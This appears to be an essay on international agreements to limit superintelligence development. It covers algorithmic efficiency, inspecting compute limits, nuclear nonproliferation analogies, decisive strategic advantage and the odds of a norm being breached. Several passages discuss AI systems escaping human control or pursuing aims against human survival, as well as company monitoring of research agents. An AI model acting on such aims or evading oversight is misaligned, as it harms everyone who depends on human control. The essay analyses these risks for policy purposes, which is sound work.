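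The slower rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses that study to estimate that training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The faster rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the capabilities of many models on a common scale, then uses their training compute and release dates to work out how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

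Both rates are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives estimates from 1 to 50 times a year, so after two years the compute allowed under the limit could be worth the same as before or 2,500 times as much. For models that used the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is higher, at about nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

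Progress may also be much slower at small scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years (about 2.7 times a year) with a gain that could be only 20-fold (about 1.35 times a year) for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A limit far below the frontier might therefore loosen more slowly than the usual rates suggest, although 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the draft's limit. The same study attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change from an older network design to the transformer, which most language models now use. A limit could hold for years and then loosen suddenly when someone found a better design.

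All these rates describe periods when researchers could work and publish fairly freely. A ban on efficiency research should slow progress, but automated research could speed it up. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the same work.

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms also make inspection harder. Chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fifteenfold in two years, and inspectors have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

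### Inspect near the line, or stay far below it

Governments could let developers work close to the frontier under inspection, as they let Japan keep its plutonium. This would preserve the most benefits. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, help make AI systems safe and strengthen defences against dangerous ones. Companies would also accept this rule more readily than a ban on improving their models.

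The risk is that inspectors would have only a few months to notice a gradual change. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and its monitoring system analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Staff reviewed only about 50 high-priority cases a week. Outside inspectors would face the same volume of work and would also have to decide which of it was leading towards superintelligence.

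Monitoring only the most capable model would not be enough either. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.

Setting the permitted level far below the frontier would give inspectors more room for error. The public could keep using existing models but would lose the advances in medicine and science that better ones might have brought, and safety researchers would lose stronger tools. Barnett expects the political difficulty to grow as investors build data centres for future models and society comes to depend on AI, so governments that wait may find this limit much harder to impose.

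A low training limit would not remove existing latency. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research makes Scher and colleagues' judgement that existing models could safely keep running less convincing. Governments might therefore have to monitor how companies use these models under either policy.

Gan's scenario suggests that how much risk a pause might remove depends on whether the first country to finish then makes the other's programme safe. If it does, a two-year joint pause with continued safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent, when both countries race, to 7 per cent. If the second country's programme remains dangerous, the pause cuts the probability only from 99 to 79 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when one country develops at full speed, so someone who thinks the danger is remote will see much less benefit in stopping.

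For anyone who takes the danger seriously, a wide margin is the better choice while nobody can measure the distance to superintelligence. Governments can later raise a limit that is too strict, but if the limit is too loose and a company builds a model that is too capable, they cannot verify that the company has deleted it. A wide margin would still do harm by delaying better models, because some people would die waiting for treatments those models might have found. Governments would therefore need to keep testing whether the margin was wider than necessary.

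## Why one successful bid differs from one more nuclear-armed state

The margin a norm needs depends on how much harm a single breach could do. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built their first nuclear weapons after the NPT took effect in 1970, but the nonproliferation norm still restrains nearly every other country. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that the world could absorb even one breach of a norm against building it.

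A new nuclear-armed state faces others that already have the bomb. North Korea can deter an invasion with its warheads, but it cannot use them to rule South Korea or Japan, because attacking them would invite its own destruction. A warhead in storage does no damage, and it cannot produce more warheads. A government that wants a larger arsenal has to make more fissile material and build more weapons, which takes years. Its neighbours can use that time to strengthen their alliances and defences.

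### How many nuclear states are too many?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the world could tolerate more nuclear-armed states and might even be more peaceful with them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses. They can expect this in a conventional war, where even the loser expects limited damage, but against a nuclear-armed opponent, no leader can know how many cities their country would lose even if it won.

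Waltz thought a small arsenal could deter almost as well as a large one. A poor country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and an attacker would have to be sure of destroying every real one. Once a country could retaliate, he argued, extra weapons added little, so the United States was no safer for having ten thousand warheads when the Soviet Union had six thousand. Better weapons also added little, because missiles do not have to fight other missiles. Waltz contrasted this with the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, whose range and firepower made older battleships obsolete.

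He wanted nuclear weapons to spread only slowly, so that governments would have time to learn to live with them. He accepted that a small nuclear state might one day fire some of its weapons, but he expected the damage to remain regional because the great powers would stay out of the conflict.

Scott Sagan's reply, *More Will Be Worse*, appears in a book the two men wrote together and rejects the assumption that a state acts like one rational person. For deterrence to be stable, a state with the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one, each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike, and nobody must launch by accident or without authority. Meeting these conditions depends on military organisations, which follow routines and whose units pursue their own narrow goals. Officers may also favour preventive war more than civilians do, partly because they are trained to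 focus on military victory rather than its political drawbacks. Sagan treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because civilian control of its military is strong. If such problems occur there, he expects worse in new nuclear states with weaker governments. He compares the Cold War to thin ice that two states once managed to cross.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post, calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz a "completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. Even if Sagan were right, the result might be an accident or a regional war. Millions of people could die, but most governments would still exist and could respond, perhaps by enforcing the norm more strictly. Sagan argues that each new arsenal makes a disaster more likely, which is a weaker claim than saying the arsenal is itself the disaster.

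Waltz's reassurance also depends on two conditions that may not hold for superintelligence. The first is that at least two states have the weapon. He thought nuclear threats had worked better when only the United States had the bomb, and that President Truman's may have helped get Soviet troops out of the Azerbaijan region of Iran in 1946. The second is that the weapon remains useful when a rival has a better one. An AI system that breaks into networks or plans military operations competes directly with the other side's systems, so it may be more like the *Dreadnought* than a missile.

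### An advantage that no rival can answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition and examines whether advanced AI would provide such a lead. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work, which is a lower standard than superintelligence.

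The argument starts with how quickly AI could advance if AI systems did the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines ten thousand copies of an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if they made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The speed-up could be much smaller if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if the AI researchers have to wait for chips and experiments.

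A fast start is not enough to dominate rivals if they can keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can stay close by stealing a model's weights or by training their own models on its answers. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means security that can withstand the best-resourced governments. But stolen weights help only a country with the chips and skilled staff to run and improve the model. A rival that could not catch up might still resort to sabotage.

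The lead must also give the state power over other states, including nuclear-armed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of such power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue rivals in most contests, for instance by disabling their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but could not disarm them. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome their nuclear deterrents, perhaps by locating hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting missiles.

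In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist James Fearon doubts that any government could rely on AI for a disarming strike or a perfect defence. He argues that an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its command systems off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, even a country with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But this would protect only states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them, so other states would have a new reason to want the bomb.

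The American nuclear monopoly is another reason for doubt. From 1945 to 1949 no other country had the bomb, yet the United States neither took over the world nor stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that superintelligence is more than a new weapon, because its owner could use it to develop every later weapon faster.

Finally, the owner has to keep control of the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very rapid progress, which is the kind most likely to create a large lead, would also make loss of control more likely. If control were lost, no government would have the advantage.

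### A system that nobody controls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect this outcome no matter who builds superintelligence. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that nobody is close to being able to use it for anyone's benefit, and that building it would be "global suicide".

For this to be true, the finished system would have to pursue aims that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human survival. The usual reason for expecting this, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a badly designed system might try to acquire them at human expense. The system would also have to be capable enough to overcome human resistance, and people would have to be unable to recover afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues think there may be only one chance, since developers cannot rehearse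 the later stages of fully automated AI research without risking the disaster. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such research at full speed with existing safeguards.

Each of these steps could fail. Safety researchers may learn to give AI systems the aims they intend. Some supporters of fast development say better models would help with this, both as objects of study and as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have to work with each generation of models. Flawed aims might also do only limited harm. Or a weaker system might try to escape control and fail, which would warn everyone before a stronger one existed. Nobody can get decisive evidence on how likely these outcomes are until superintelligence is much closer.

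The decisive-advantage argument applies only if somebody controls the superintelligence, so it and the loss-of-control argument cannot both be true of the same system at the same time. But refuting one does not refute the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if an AI takeover turned out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might become more likely, because people would have a powerful system that did what they told it.

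### The odds of at least one breach

If a single breach could be decisive, it matters less how many countries comply than how long it takes for one to break the rule. Four states first built nuclear weapons in the 56 years after the NPT took effect, or about 0.07 a year. Assume that breaches happen independently and at a constant rate r. The chance of at least one in t years is then

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

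With r = 4/56, the chance is about 51 per cent in ten years and 76 per cent in twenty. This is an illustration and not a forecast for AI. The result changes a lot with what one counts:

| What one counts | Rate per year | At least one in 10 years | At least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear-armed states since 1970 | 0.071 | 51% | 76% |
| Only North Korea, which had joined the NPT | 0.018 | 16% | 30% |
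| Nuclear-armed states in the first 35 years of the nuclear age (Waltz's count of seven) | 0.20 | 86% | 98% |
| Successful bids, if AI breaches came at the post-1970 rate and one in ten succeeded | 0.0071 | 7% | 13% |

For AI, counting all four states may be a better comparison than counting only North Korea, because a superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement could be just as dangerous as one built by a member.

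Four events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent interval puts the ten-year chance anywhere from 18 to 84 per cent. No new state has acquired the bomb since North Korea's first test in 2006, but this is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen, because a twenty-year gap would happen about 24 per cent of the time at a constant rate of four every 56 years.

The nuclear rate may not apply to AI. The AI rate could be lower, because few countries have enough advanced chips and governments might watch those countries more closely than they watched Israel or Pakistan. It could be higher, because companies as well as states can try to build superintelligence, and training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. American pressure also held down the nuclear rate, and no outside power has comparable influence over the United States or China. The rate might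 change during an agreement. One breach might also quickly provoke others, whereas the formula assumes that breaches are independent.

The formula is more useful for showing how demanding the standard would be. To keep the chance of a successful bid below 1 per cent over twenty years, successes could occur no more than about once every 2,000 years on average. New nuclear-armed states have appeared about 140 times as often since 1970. A norm that worked only as well as the nonproliferation norm would therefore delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

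Delay may help greatly if researchers use it to make AI controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares think eighty years might well be enough, and they cite the record since 1945 as encouragement. But every nuclear-armed state except the United States first acquired its weapons in that period. If a norm against building superintelligence were breached as often as states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1970, the chance of eighty years without a breach would be about 0.3 per cent.

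### The case for gradual change

All of this assumes that somebody could win suddenly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". He also thinks it will arrive unevenly. Causes in biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making interact in such complicated ways that greater intelligence may not bring quick results. Scientists still have to validate discoveries, and factories still have to make the goods. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on everyone else.

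The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products and from getting organisations to use those products. They expect AI's effects to take decades to spread because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A government could own the best system in the world and still have an army, civil service and economy designed for older technology.

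If a government needs years to turn better AI into military strength, a rival six months behind, as in Gan's model, would have a similar system long before the leader could dominate. Defenders would also have time to fix software flaws and protect power grids. Several countries would then have very powerful AI but none could dominate, as with nuclear weapons, so the world could probably tolerate a breach of the norm.

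Mazarr therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and watch each other's progress closely, while the United States keeps investing so as not to fall far behind. Above all, he wants society to become more resilient through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for disaster recovery. He considers this approach safer than the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. He expects serious dangers on the way, including AI-designed pathogens and systems that escape control, but he sees them as a series of separate threats rather than one decisive defeat.

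This case is weakest on AI research itself. If automation made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The follower would also speed up once it automated its own research, but it might be far behind by then. The areas where Mazarr expects slow results do not include software, where a company can test and use a new idea without building anything physical. If capabilities arrive unevenly, AI research and cyberattack could be among the first to arrive.

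Slow adoption also offers little protection against loss of control, because a company can use a model to design its successor before any army or hospital has bought the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against fears of domination by one country than against fears of losing control.

Gradual change could even make a crisis more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments are unsure how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it feared a decisive breakthrough, even if none was possible. Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts, but expects leaders on both sides to notice that progress is gradual.

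To protect American AI from attack, he suggests hiding some of the infrastructure and spreading it out. That would also make a norm harder to verify, because inspectors would need the infrastructure to be visible and concentrated.

### When self-interest supports the norm

A government that builds a bomb usually expects to be safer with it, so the nonproliferation norm requires it to give up something it wants. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence bid would endanger the country that made it as much as any other, so even a ruler who cared nothing for treaties would have a reason to hold back. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die. On their view, building superintelligence is legally similar to acquiring a bomb, but the consequences for the builder would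 be like those of starting a nuclear war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more moderate version of this argument by scoring each outcome. They ask readers to focus on the order of the scores, not their exact size. The table gives one country's scores, and its last column extends their method to the belief that any successful bid kills everyone.

| Outcome for one country | Usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | If any success kills everyone |
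|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With the usual scores, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race because of the added danger, and the score for racing alone because it may not bring domination. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Restraint is therefore safe only for a country that trusts its rival to hold back too. They argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and cooperation can reduce the chance further. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

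In the last column, racing never helps, and each country also has a strong reason to stop the other. Most leaders would fall somewhere between this belief and the usual case. Suppose a leader thinks that a lone bid has a probability p of killing everyone and otherwise brings victory. With 4 for victory, 0 for death and 3 for mutual restraint, the bid looks worthwhile if

4 × (1 − p) > 3

which is true for any p below 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a leader who saw a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power might be reckless enough to try. They think the real odds are far worse, but the leader would act on the odds as he saw them.

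Fear of losing can make people accept even higher risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 5 per cent risk is about 17,000 times as high.

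So the self-interest argument persuades only people who believe its premise, and even some who take the danger seriously favour moving fast. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Someone with that view may see a dangerous bid by their own side as the lesser evil.

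Sagan's criticism of Waltz also applies to the self-interest argument, which treats a country as one person who weighs the risk and decides. But a company or ministry might pursue a bid because its staff have targets to meet, and a laboratory far down the hierarchy could carry on even if the president understood the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that not everyone has to be convinced. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain believed that their own survival was at stake, and said clearly that they would respond to any bid with force, a sceptical ruler elsewhere would probably not risk one. They would accept even a war to stop a bid. The threat of force could restrain a small country, but would be far less effective if the sceptic governed the United States or China.

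The argument therefore depends most on people in those two countries believing in the danger, and that belief may be hard to sustain. Nothing has proved the danger of AI as Hiroshima proved that of nuclear weapons, and comparable proof might come too late to act on. In the meantime, each powerful system that stayed under control would make the danger easier to dismiss. Leaders could not be sure whether such systems were safe because developers had learned to control AI or because none had yet been capable enough to escape.
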